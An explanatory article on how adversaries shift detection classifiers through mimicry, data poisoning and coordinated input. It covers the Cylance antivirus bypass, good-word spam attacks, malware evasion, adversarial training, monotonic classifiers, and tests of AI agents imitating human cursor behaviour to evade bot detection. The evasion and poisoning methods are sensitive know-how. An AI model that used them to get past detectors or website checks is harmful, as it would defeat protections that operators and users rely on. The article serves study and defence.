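# How adversaries shift detection classifiers through mimicry, data poisoning and coordinated input

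## How a detector's probability can be moved without breaking the detector

Detection classifiers are programs that sort items into harmful and harmless. Mail services use them against spam, antivirus companies against malware, banks against fraud, and social platforms against bots and misleading posts. Many use a model fitted to past examples to give each new item a score, which is the probability that the item is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and when a score passes it the system acts, for instance by blocking the item or sending it to a human reviewer.

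Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors therefore have good reason to try to change the score itself. They can do this without breaking into anything, because much of the evidence behind the score comes from outside the system, and some of it comes from them. They write the messages that the filter checks. They can also leave examples where a detector's developers will collect them, or open many accounts and send in reports or ratings. Research on such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on spam filters already in use back to 2004. They date the first known attack through training data to 2006, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

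### From evidence to a probability

A feature is a measurable property of an item, such as whether an email contains a certain word, how old an account is, or how many payments a card made in the last hour. A feature is evidence if it appears more often in one class than in the other, and the likelihood ratio measures that difference. If 40% of fraudulent accounts and 2% of honest ones show a certain signal, its likelihood ratio is 40/2, or 20. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the account is honest.

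The calculation also needs a starting point, which is the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact harmful. At a base rate of 1% there is one harmful item for every 99 harmless ones, so the odds before looking at any evidence are 1/99. Bayes' theorem gives the odds afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

When signals are independent within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply. If an account shows three signals with ratios of 20, 10 and 5, the combined ratio is 1,000. With prior odds of fraud of 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 1,000/99, or roughly ten to one, and the probability of fraud is 1,000/1,099, or 91%.

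Real detectors are rarely this simple. Signals overlap, and a model that multiplies them as though they were independent will be overconfident. A logistic regression adds weights, which is equivalent to multiplying ratios on a log scale, while a neural network has no explicit list of ratios. But every model's output depends on the item's features, how much weight training gave them, and how common harm was in the training data.

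The base rate affects the probability that an alarm is real more than most people expect. In *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas lecture on detecting network break-ins, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both hostile and ordinary connections. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9, which raises the odds that a connection is hostile from 1/99 to only 9/99, so about 92% of alarms are false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

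An operator who gets too many false positives (harmless items flagged) will raise the threshold, which causes more false negatives (harmful items missed). A threshold of 80%, for example, makes sense to someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss. That threshold is 4 to 1 in odds, so starting from odds of 1/99, the evidence has to multiply the odds by at least 396 to reach it. The evidence on the account above multiplies them by 1,000, so anything that divides that factor by a little over two and a half will let the account through.

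### Where the ratios and the base rate come from

Developers estimate these quantities from training data, which consists of past items labeled with what they turned out to be. Malware authors rewrite their programs, and fraudsters and ordinary customers change their habits. This drift makes a detector less accurate over time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes the usual remedy for Windows malware, which is to retrain the detector periodically on recent samples. Some developers replace the old model with one trained on all the data they have, while others continue training the old model on newly labeled data. Either way, a bad example from last year can still affect today's scores.

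Deployment produces feedback for retraining the detector, and the retrained model goes back into deployment. This cycle relies on stationarity, the assumption that the items a detector will meet come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that attackers can easily break this assumption if they control some of the data used in training or encountered in deployment. They call learning under those conditions the crux of the problem.

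How much an adversary can control depends largely on who supplies the labels. To label new malware properly, an expert has to take the program apart, or analysts have to watch what it does in a sandbox, a sealed-off machine. Neither method keeps up with the volume, so it is tempting to use labels that are easier to get, from user reports, the verdicts of other detectors, and open-source data. Open-source data here means data that anyone can obtain and often contribute to, so someone without access to a company's servers can still add to the pool from which the company takes its examples.

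An adversary does not control all of a detector's input, however. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (an earlier paper with the same title as NIST's), note that the sender of an email controls its content but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and cannot control the information that mail relays add on the way. Such features are harder to fake. Huang and colleagues also note that people who train a filter on their own inbox have no motive to mislabel their mail, whereas a large webmail service may have many malicious users who mislabel messages on purpose.

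### Three ways past the same threshold

An adversary can try to change each quantity in the calculation. The table uses the earlier example of the account with three signals and a threshold of 80%.

| Situation | Likelihood ratios | Base rate in the model | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 20, 10, 5 | 1% | 1000/99 | 91% |
| Mimicry | 0.5, 10, 5 | 1% | 25/99 | 20% |
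| Poisoned ratios | 8, 5, 3 | 1% | 120/99 | 55% |
| False "legitimate" labels | 20, 10, 5 | 0.2% | 1000/499 | 67% |

Mimicry means giving a harmful item or actor the features of legitimate ones. Suppose the strongest signal is how fast the account sends messages. The fraudster slows to a pace that is twice as common among honest users as among fraudulent ones, so the likelihood ratio for that feature drops from 20 to 0.5. The other two signals still count against the account, but they are far too weak to get it flagged. The model has not changed, and it will still flag every fraudster who has not slowed down. Slowing down also limits how much spam the account can send. If a fraudster imitates honest users perfectly, the classifier can rely only on the base rate.

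Attackers often use crude methods to lower a detector's score while it is in use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which did not require mathematical optimisation.

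The third row is data poisoning, in which the adversary adds examples to the training data so that the learned classifier changes in the adversary's favour. The signal with a ratio of 20 appeared in 40% of fraudulent accounts and 2% of honest ones. Planting accounts that show the signal and are labelled "legitimate" raises its apparent frequency among honest accounts. About three planted accounts for every hundred genuine honest ones raise it to 5%, which reduces the ratio to 40/5, or 8. Similar poisoning brings the ratios of the other two signals to 5 and 3. Unlike the mimic, the fraudster in this row behaves exactly as before, and so can anyone else who shows the same signals.

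False labels can also lower the base rate a model learns. Among 100,000 past accounts, 1,000 were fraudulent, but the records list 800 of those as legitimate, perhaps because a large group of accounts vouched for one another. This is an example of coordinated input, which is reports, ratings or other feedback from many accounts acting together. A model fitted to these records starts from a base rate of 0.2% instead of 1%, and the same three signals now yield a probability of 67%. This example keeps the ratios fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice, the 800 mislabelled accounts would also make the signals look more common among honest users, which would lower the score further.

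In all three cases, the offender gets past the detector even though the code runs as its developers intended and the calculations are correct.

Milder manipulation would also have worked. An adversary could få the same result by lowering the strongest ratio below 8 without changing the base rate, or by lowering the learned base rate below 0.4% without changing the ratios. Even smaller shifts can work in combination. Lowering the strongest ratio from 20 to 12, or the base rate to 0.6%, isn't enough alone because each leaves the score at 86%, but doing both lowers it to 78%, which is enough.

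The same methods can raise a score. An honest account that happens to show two suspicious signals, with ratios of 10 and 5, scores 34%, and the system doesn't flag it. If an adversary plants fraudulent-looking examples until a harmless third feature of that account has a ratio of 10, the score rises to 83% and the system flags the account.

### The standard classification of attacks

The vocabulary for these attacks comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes. The first is influence. Causative attacks alter the training process, while exploratory attacks target the deployed classifier without altering its training. The second is the kind of damage. Integrity attacks get harmful items accepted, and availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes useless.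 The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few items to indiscriminate attacks on a whole class.

By 2010 the group had tied availability more closely to false alarms and had illustrated the resulting eight classes with imagined attacks on a spam filter:

| | Aim: missed harm (integrity) | Aim: false alarms or disruption (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| On training, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
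| On training, indiscriminate | Mis-train it to pass any of several spam messages | Mis-train it to block normal mail broadly |
| On deployed use, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox |
| On deployed use, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message | Flood any of several inboxes |

The top left cell shows a training attack that needs no false labels. Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages made of the same words as the planned advertisement, in a different order. A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so once it has trained on the harmless messages, it treats the advertisement as harmless too. Barreno and colleagues note that the filter has to retrain on the preparatory mail before the campaign starts, and that words very strongly linked to spam are hard to make seem harmless this way. To get normal mail blocked, the spammer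 instead mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

In these terms, the mimic in the worked example carries out an exploratory integrity attack. Poisoning ratios and supplying false labels are causative integrity attacks, and framing the innocent account is a causative availability attack. Huang and colleagues later added another kind of damage, stealing private information from a model, which matters little for detection.

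NIST's taxonomy, last revised in March 2025, keeps most of this skeleton under newer names. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by stage, into training and deployment. Changing an item so that a deployed model misclassifies it is evasion. Mimicry is one form of evasion, though others involve tiny alterations that do not make an item look more legitimate to a person at all. On the training side, the taxonomy distinguishes several kinds of data poisoning:

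- Availability poisoning degrades the model on more or less everything.
- Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a small number of chosen items.
- Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any item that contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing, so the attacker needs access both to the training data and to the later input.

Clean-label poisoning overlaps with these categories. The attacker can submit examples but cannot choose their labels, as when someone uploads files to a shared malware service and antivirus engines label them.

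The two schemes use "availability" differently, which can cause confusion. The Berkeley group calls getting a filter to block a single competitor's message an availability attack, because legitimate mail does not arrive. In NIST's scheme, availability poisoning is typically indiscriminate, and an attack that changes a few predictions to suit the attacker violates integrity, whichever way it changes them. NIST's scheme would therefore class the attack on the competitor's message as targeted poisoning.

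NIST's list has no separate class for coordinated input. When reports become training labels, it is a kind of data poisoning. When a system acts directly on the number of reports or ratings, it is closer to evasion, because the coordinated accounts supply false evidence at the moment of decision.

Both schemes also account for what the attacker knows. Secrecy about the method is a weak defence, and Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the adversary knows the learning algorithm, as cryptographers do with encryption. An attacker who knows less can experiment, learning something about where the threshold lies from every "request denied". Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

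### Why a shift is harder to notice than a failure

When a detector stops working, people notice because mail piles up or customers complain. A shift is harder to notice because the detector still produces plausible scores and catches most of what it used to catch. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that users who notice a failure may abandon the system, and that the risk can be greater if they don't notice.

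The usual measure of quality is clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on ordinary test items that nobody has manipulated. When harm is rare, this measure barely reflects changes in how much of it the detector misses. Among 100,000 items of which 1,000 are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A good one might catch 900 of the harmful items and wrongly flag 200 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 99.7%. If an adversary then gets 50 more harmful items past the good detector, its true accuracy falls to 99.65%, a change that most operators would put down to chance. If the 50 are also recorded as legitimate, which is likely when reviewers look only at what the detector flags, the measured accuracy does not change, and the next round of retraining will use those items as examples of good behaviour.

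How easily operators can detect an attack depends on its aim. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they can usually detect availability poisoning by watching standard performance metrics, because the degradation is large. Targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a small set of items, so the metrics do not change unless the test data include those items or the trigger.

More careful measurement would help if there were reliable labels to measure against. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists inaccurate or unstable labels among common pitfalls, and adds that changes in adversaries' behaviour can alter the ratio between the classes over time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list, which also includes neglect of the base rate, before designing an experiment.

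Labels also arrive late, and estimates of the delay for fraud vary widely. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay between a decision and learning its true outcome at 30 to 180 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites work on card payments that assumes several days, to give customers time to react, but gives months to years for insurance claims. In organised abuse of online platforms, *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) found that labels were delayed by weeks to months and systematically incomplete, so the performance of detectors trained on them could not be reliably evaluated. Malware labels are late because sandboxes cannot keep pace with daily submissions, and *ADAPT* (2025) describes long analysis queues that leave users exposed to new threats.

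Some operators monitor only the input, without labels, and raise an alarm when the mix of features changes. This catches many natural forms of drift but works badly against the attacks described here. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* notes that such monitors miss a changed link between features and harm unless the features themselves also shift. In successful mimicry, the features look normal almost by definition. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that building a second detector to spot manipulated items is as hard as building a classifier that withstands them.

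The Berkeley group warned in 2006 that gradual attacks on a continuously trained detector may be hard to detect. They suggested a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random points that resemble them. If a retrained detector suddenly misses an unusual number of these, someone may have tampered with its training. The labels in such a set are trustworthy and available without delay. But the set can only reveal a shift that affects attacks resembling those already in it, and an adversary who trains the detector to misclassify one new item may leave its results on all the old ones unchanged.

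## Cylance antivirus: malware that borrowed the features of a game

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, showed that CylancePROTECT, a leading antivirus product, would pass most known malware as harmless if the files also contained text from a popular video game. The product, made by BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, used a neural network to score each program so that it could catch malware nobody had seen before.

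Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the network used about 7,000 features of a file, many of which depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text. Scores ran from -1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most benign. A barely altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, scored -852, and adding the game's text raised its score to +999.

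The game mattered because it was on a short list of program families for which Cylance could overrule the network. Skylight guessed that Cylance had listed the game to stop false alarms and had later retrained the network to recognise it, which would have left the network strongly associating the game's text with safety. Disguising malware as a program on the list looked impractical, because that comparison used thousands of features and some were very hard to change, but the network's score was much easier to shift.

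The added text worked on all ten of the top malware programs on a published list for May 2019, and on most of a larger set of 384 malicious files. Reports of the success rate on the larger set differ. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives Skylight's figure as over 83%, and SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* gives it as almost 90%. Skylight's own post gives 88.54% when more of the same text was added. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), put the reported rate at about 85% and added that Cylance's internal tests had found 50%. CERT/CC wrote that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

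Cylance denied that the technique was a "universal bypass" and told the press that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. But Skylight had also run modified files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product had stopped them.

### The fix, and why CERT/CC doubted it

Cylance announced a fix on 21 July, three days after Skylight's post. It added controls to the program that reads files, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. In September Skylight reported that the trick still worked on the home edition, and said it had been unable to check the business edition.

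CERT/CC expected the fix to stop this particular text and make similar tricks harder to find, but not to remove the weakness. Machine learning models commonly rely heavily on specific details, and CERT/CC thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on the network's similarity to others that researchers had already fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. It also thought Skylight's way of finding the features would probably work on other companies' products. It advised keeping older methods, such as signatures and fixed rules, alongside machine learning.

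The argument was partly an analogy, and CERT/CC said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits an attacker. But a 2014 study of malicious PDF files, described below, had already found that their structure did little to limit attackers.

### How harmless content cancels harmful evidence

The multiplication of likelihood ratios in the previous section becomes addition if one takes logarithms:

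log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

Each feature now adds a fixed amount to the log-odds or subtracts one. Suppose a malicious file has log-odds of +6 (in natural logarithms), or odds of about 403 to 1 and a probability of 99.8%. Its author adds features that are common in legitimate programs, each worth -0.4. Twelve of them bring the log-odds down to 1.2 and the probability to 77%, already below the 80% threshold used earlier. Fifteen bring the log-odds to zero and the probability to 50%, and twenty bring the probability to 12%. The file still contains all the evidence that it is malicious, and that evidence counts for as much as before.

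This mimicry is easier than the imitation of human behaviour that bots attempt. It also requires no sacrifice from the attacker, whereas the fraudster who slowed down had to give up some spam. The size of the change hardly matters either, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out. No victim looks at the bytes of a program, whereas someone who alters a bank's logo to fool a spam filter must keep it recognisable to the reader.

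Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) show in *More Is Never Less* that the first layer of a standard neural network for this kind of data computes a weighted sum over the features present. An attacker can therefore add features that cancel a signal of malice within the sum, or that build up signals of harmlessness until they outweigh the signal of malice.

### Good words in spam, dummy content in PDFs

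Spammers were using the same trick in the early 2000s. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well it worked on two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Both add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. They trained the filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and counted how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through.

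Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become evidence of spam. Common English words worked, but it took more than 800 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and fewer than 150 were enough with the best source of words for each filter. A spammer could do this without any contact with the filter, but one who could send test messages and see which got through needed even fewer words. After about 3,000 to 4,000 tests, 59 words defeated naive Bayes and 20 defeated logistic regression. After more than 60,000 tests, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

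At the same rate of false positives, logistic regression missed 31% less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it could be evaded with fewer borrowed words. Its advantage came partly from giving some words very large weights, and those were the most useful words to borrow. Ranking the filters by accuracy on unaltered messages would therefore have put the more fragile one first.

The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Under attack, the amount of spam blocked fell by between 63% and nearly 100%. Retraining on messages that contained the borrowed words restored both filters to about their original performance. This relies on the operator retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which they assumed but did not test.

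Nine years later, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested imitation on PDFrate, a working online service that reported how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees vote, and 202 features such as the number of fonts or the length of the author's name. Šrndić and Laskov could reconstruct 135 of the features from published descriptions and could change 68, 33 of which could only be increased. They changed them by adding dummy content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored.

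The researchers took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data and gave them feature values closer to those of harmless documents. They repeated this at four levels of attacker knowledge. The simulated attacker always knew the features, and at some levels also had the training data, the type of classifier, or both. The files' median score fell from close to 100% to between 28% and 42%, depending on the version of the attack, and a separate analysis service confirmed that the files were still malicious. In five of the six versions, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as harmless at a threshold of 50%.

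Attackers who knew only the features brought the median down to about a third, and those with complete knowledge brought it only a few points lower. Keeping the algorithm or the training data secret would therefore have given PDFrate little protection. PDFrate's random forest does not add up weights as the spam filters did, so imitation can also work against detectors that are not simple sums.

### Evasion in 2026

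Attackers now need far fewer tests. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking program against Android malware detectors by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. The attacker adds pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one, and learns which pieces to add and when to submit the result. The target returns only a verdict of "malicious" or "benign".

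The attacker first practises on a stand-in, a detector that the researchers trained on different data. The researchers then tested the attack on seven types of detector with three sets of features, using only malware that every detector had caught in its original form. Within 20 submissions per app, 78.8% of the malware got through, and the average number of submissions was 7.4. Under the same conditions, the best earlier attack on Android detectors reached 65.2%, and the best of five reinforcement-learning designs adapted from attacks on Windows detectors reached about 73%. The new attack's success rate was 96.6% when the target was of the same type as the stand-in and used the same features, and 73% when the two differed in type, features and training period.

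Twenty submissions is far fewer than the thousands of test messages in the spam study, or the "typically under 1,000" in NIST's taxonomy. The comparison somewhat understates the new attack's effort, because it leaves out the practice on the stand-in. But an operator never sees that practice, so watching for repeated submissions is less useful than it used to be. An attacker in the study that chose harmless code at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the weakness lies in how the detectors respond to added content, regardless of how the attacker chooses it.

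Making a detector mistake an item for one particular thing is harder than making it miss the item. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that achieved the harder goal without submitting anything to the target. It was aimed at classifiers that compare functions, the small units that make up programs. Security teams can use these classifiers to find known malicious or vulnerable code inside larger software. The attack rebuilds a function so that its branching structure and mix of instructions resemble those of a chosen harmless function, without changing what the rebuilt function does.

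The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier matched the altered function to the chosen target and no longer matched it to the original. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average across eight classifiers, and 25% of the time against the most resilient one. Copying only the target's structure or only its instructions did not work reliably. Ordinary obfuscation, which scrambles code to make it hard to analyse, almost never produced a match with the chosen target.

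In a second test, the researchers disguised 60 functions with known security holes as the repaired versions of the same functions. Depending on the classifier, about a quarter to a third passed as repaired. The method works only if the target is at least as complex as the code it hides and the attacker has the source code of both. The functions in the main tests also made no calls to the operating system, but most real malware has to make such calls.

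### Training on the attack

The most common defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own detector, label the disguised files that evade it "malicious", add them to the training data and retrain, usually for several rounds. PDFrate's designers had proposed an early version, which Šrndić and Laskov tested. It worked well against the attack it anticipated, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against an attack Šrndić and Laskov devised. Training the detector on examples of that attack restored the protection.

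The 2026 results are better, but they have the same weakness. McFadden and colleagues trained the seven Android detectors for 15 rounds against their learned attacker, then tested them against attackers with full access to the detector. Without such training, these attackers succeed almost every time. After it, the learned attack succeeded in 9.9% of cases, and an older attack that the detectors had not trained on succeeded in 16.3%. Training on the older attack gave much less protection, with the learned attack succeeding in 62.4% of cases and the older one in 35.6%. The researchers attribute this difference to the variety of the training examples. The older attack always makes the change that looks best at each step, so it yields a narrow set of examples, while the learned attack produces many different disguises as it explores.

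In both tests, the attacker could use only modifications that had been available during training. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the detectors against half of the code fragments. Attackers limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attackers who could also use the other half succeeded 91.3% of the time. This training makes a detector robust to the modifications it covers, but real attackers can use others.

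The training also made the detectors somewhat worse on unmodified apps at first. The usual measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. In the first month after training, the hardened detectors had an average F1 of 74.8, compared with 80.4 for the ordinary ones. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better (29.5 against 26.7), though by then drift had made both perform poorly.

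Retraining detectors to keep up with drift can undo the protection from hardening them. When the researchers hardened the detectors once and then updated them each month on ordinary new apps, a fixed attacker's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly disguised malware to every update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss of F1. The 0.6% figure is probably optimistic, because the attacker was not updated after its initial training.

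Results for other detectors are mixed. For Windows malware, Gimenez and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped about 95% of a set of automated attacks without reducing detection. Sauger and colleagues tried it on three of their function classifiers, and only one became clearly more resistant without serious damage. The second got better at recognising the original function but could still be fooled by the disguise, and the third lost most of its ability to tell functions apart.

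### Monotonic classifiers

Another approach is to build a monotonic classifier, in which adding content to a file can never lower its malice score. If one file has at least as much of every feature as another, its score must be at least as high. In the worked example, this rules out negative weights, so the fifteen borrowed features do not change the score, and the file stays at +6 however much harmless material it contains.

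The drawback is that the detector also ignores genuine evidence that a program is harmless. A legitimate remote-support program might share some features with spyware, worth +2 in total, and have many reassuring ones, worth -5. An ordinary detector would score it -3, a 5% probability of malware. Without the reassuring features, the score would be +2, or 88%, and the system would block the program. Raising the threshold would clear it but let more malware through. When Incer and colleagues applied the idea to malware in 2018, the detection rate fell by 13%, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019).

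If Skylight's guess about the game is right, Cylance faced the same dilemma. Because the game kept setting off false alarms, the network had learned to treat the game's text as evidence that a file was safe. A monotonic detector would have ignored that text in the malware, but it could not have used the text to clear the game.

Gimenez and colleagues proved that any detector that withstands a given set of modifications is equivalent to some processing of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. The proof does not provide a processing step that also makes the detector accurate, and their experiments show that both robustness and accuracy depend heavily on the features used. Adding content to a file can lower some features, such as the share of the file made up of a certain byte. On a standard feature set that included some of this kind, a monotonic network resisted attack for only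 71.5% of files, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. With 40 features chosen so that an attacker without the source code could hardly reduce them, no attack on the monotonic network succeeded. However, its chance of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one was only 69%, compared with 90% for an ordinary network using the same features.

MalSets, designed by Herzog and colleagues, makes the trade-off less severe. It converts each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value at each position across all the features. Adding harmless features cannot dilute these maxima as it could a sum. The last step gives the maxima only positive or zero weights, so adding features cannot lower the score. MalSets can also use features that did not exist when it was trained, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period had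 never appeared in the training year.

None of the five attacks in the study, including one with complete knowledge of the model, got a single detected app past MalSets or any other monotonic detector. The cost in F1 on unmodified apps varied widely:

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
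| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the malware is disguised. If none is, the ordinary version of MalSets is clearly better. The researchers also simulated attackers modifying every malicious app, with the modified apps included in the monthly retraining. The ordinary version then fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attackers made their apps look even more harmless, while the monotonic version stayed at 38.4.

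The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who can remove or hide malicious features without breaking the malware can still lower its score. Monotonicity can even make it easier to get a harmless program flagged as malware, because once someone has added suspicious content to it, no further addition can lower its score. Herzog and colleagues note that their design does not prevent poisoning of the training data, and they relied on outside labels, counting an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines on a shared scanning service had flagged it.

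## Bots and AI agents that behave like people

Malware that borrows a game's text has to do so only once, because a file does not change while the scanner reads it, but a bot on a website has to move, pause and type like a person for as long as the site records it.

The term mimicry comes from research on a similar problem in intrusion detection. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described mimicry attacks on detectors that monitored the order of a program's requests to its operating system. An attacker could add harmless requests to a malicious sequence until it resembled one the detector accepted as normal.

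Websites now face this problem with AI agents, programs in which a language model reads a page and decides what to click or type. Agents use ordinary browsers, and many run errands for their owners, such as booking a flight. People can also use them to open accounts in bulk or copy a site's content. An operator who wants to treat agents differently from human visitors first has to recognise them.

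### What a website can measure

A script on the page can record every cursor movement, key press, scroll and click, with its time in milliseconds. A detector uses this record to compute features such as how curved the cursor's path is, how long a mouse button stays down, how much the gaps between keystrokes vary, and whether a click follows a movement towards the target. People's hands are slow and imprecise and never repeat a movement exactly, whereas software can click without first moving the cursor across the screen.

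*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measured these differences on a purpose-built website. Seven commercial and open-source agents each made about 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. Every agent's pointer jumped from one target to the next instead of moving continuously. Some agents pasted their text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left less than 10 milliseconds between keys on average. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

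A classifier trained on this behaviour to distinguish agents from people and identify each agent reached an F1 of 99.9 out of 100. Using only browser properties, such as screen size and fonts, the F1 was 82. When the researchers trained the behavioural classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell to between 63 and 80, though some of the errors may have been confusions between agents. Adding browser properties raised it to between 93 and 97. That improvement is probably optimistic, because five of the seven agents ran on the researchers' own three computers while the students used theirs, so the properties partly identified the test machines.

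None of these agents was trying to hide, and most still got past a widely used defence. Wang and colleagues switched on the free AI-bot blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because it identifies itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives further reason not to treat agents as a uniform group. It found that agents generally relied on the keyboard rather than the mouse, but one of the six it compared produced a human-like mix of the two.

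### A test with five levels of imitation

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tested whether detection still works against deliberate imitation. They used more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. They also simulated 5,000 sessions by conventional bots and recorded 1,025 sessions in which an AI agent, Anthropic's model Claude, carried out ten kinds of web task through Playwright, a program that lets software control a browser.

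Of four detectors trained only on people and conventional bots, a simple neural network classed 39.1% of the agents as human, a more elaborate one 34.5%, and a random forest 30.0%. The fourth, built from boosted decision trees, caught every agent. The researchers then added agents to the training data as a third class, and all three types of detector they tried caught every agent in ten runs each. They acknowledge that labelling the agents as bots would also have worked, but a site could not then treat agents and bots differently.

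These detectors had trained only on undisguised agents. The researchers tested them on agents whose imitation of people became more elaborate at each level:

| Level | What the agent imitated | Sessions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1,025 | 100% |
| 2 | Curved cursor paths and human-like delays, from hand-written rules | 150 | 100% |
| 3 | Cursor paths from a model trained on human movements | 300 | 100% |
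| 4 | The same, with added tremor and human timing | 300 | 100% |
| 5 | Recorded human cursor movements, fitted to the page | 524 | 100% |

The results held in all ten repetitions, but each repetition used the same sessions, so the 22,990 correct predictions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent predictions would be. The detectors missed none of the 524 replayed sessions, but their true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The count at level 1 includes sessions the detectors had trained on, although they also made no errors on the agents held back for testing.

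Imitation could match the shape of the cursor's path, the variety of its directions and the pauses between actions. At level 5, the agent planned its actions in advance, which removed the model's processing delays. But imitation could not match the stream of signals that a physical device produces. Moving a mouse generates a dense series of small movement reports, and turning a scroll wheel also generates reports. Playwright issues clicks and scrolls as commands, so many of those reports were missing even when the path came from a real person.

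The detectors had therefore learned to recognise the control software. Choudhary and colleagues had designed four features to capture how a language model alternates between pauses for processing and bursts of activity, but detection worked just as well without them.

To find the smallest useful set of features, the researchers trained 9,401 detectors on different combinations. Only one feature caught every agent on its own, and it did so by labelling every visitor an agent. Two features, the rate of mouse-movement reports and the variation in how long clicks lasted, were enough to catch all the agents at every level, and in the main test they mistook no person or bot for an agent. Five features also separated people from conventional bots well, with an average F1 of 99.1 across the three classes. Every detector also used seven yes-or-no properties of the browser, which are easy to fake.

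CAPTCHA sessions contain no typing or scrolling, so a detector could have learned to distinguish the tasks rather than the visitors. The researchers checked this by removing every feature tied to the task, and detection stayed at 100%. Their human data still provide little evidence about people who browse by keyboard or with assistive software, who also produce few mouse movements. The bots were simulations, and all the agent data came from one model and one control program. The attacker in the study also had to use that program, and the researchers expected that an attacker who sent input another way would probably evade detection.

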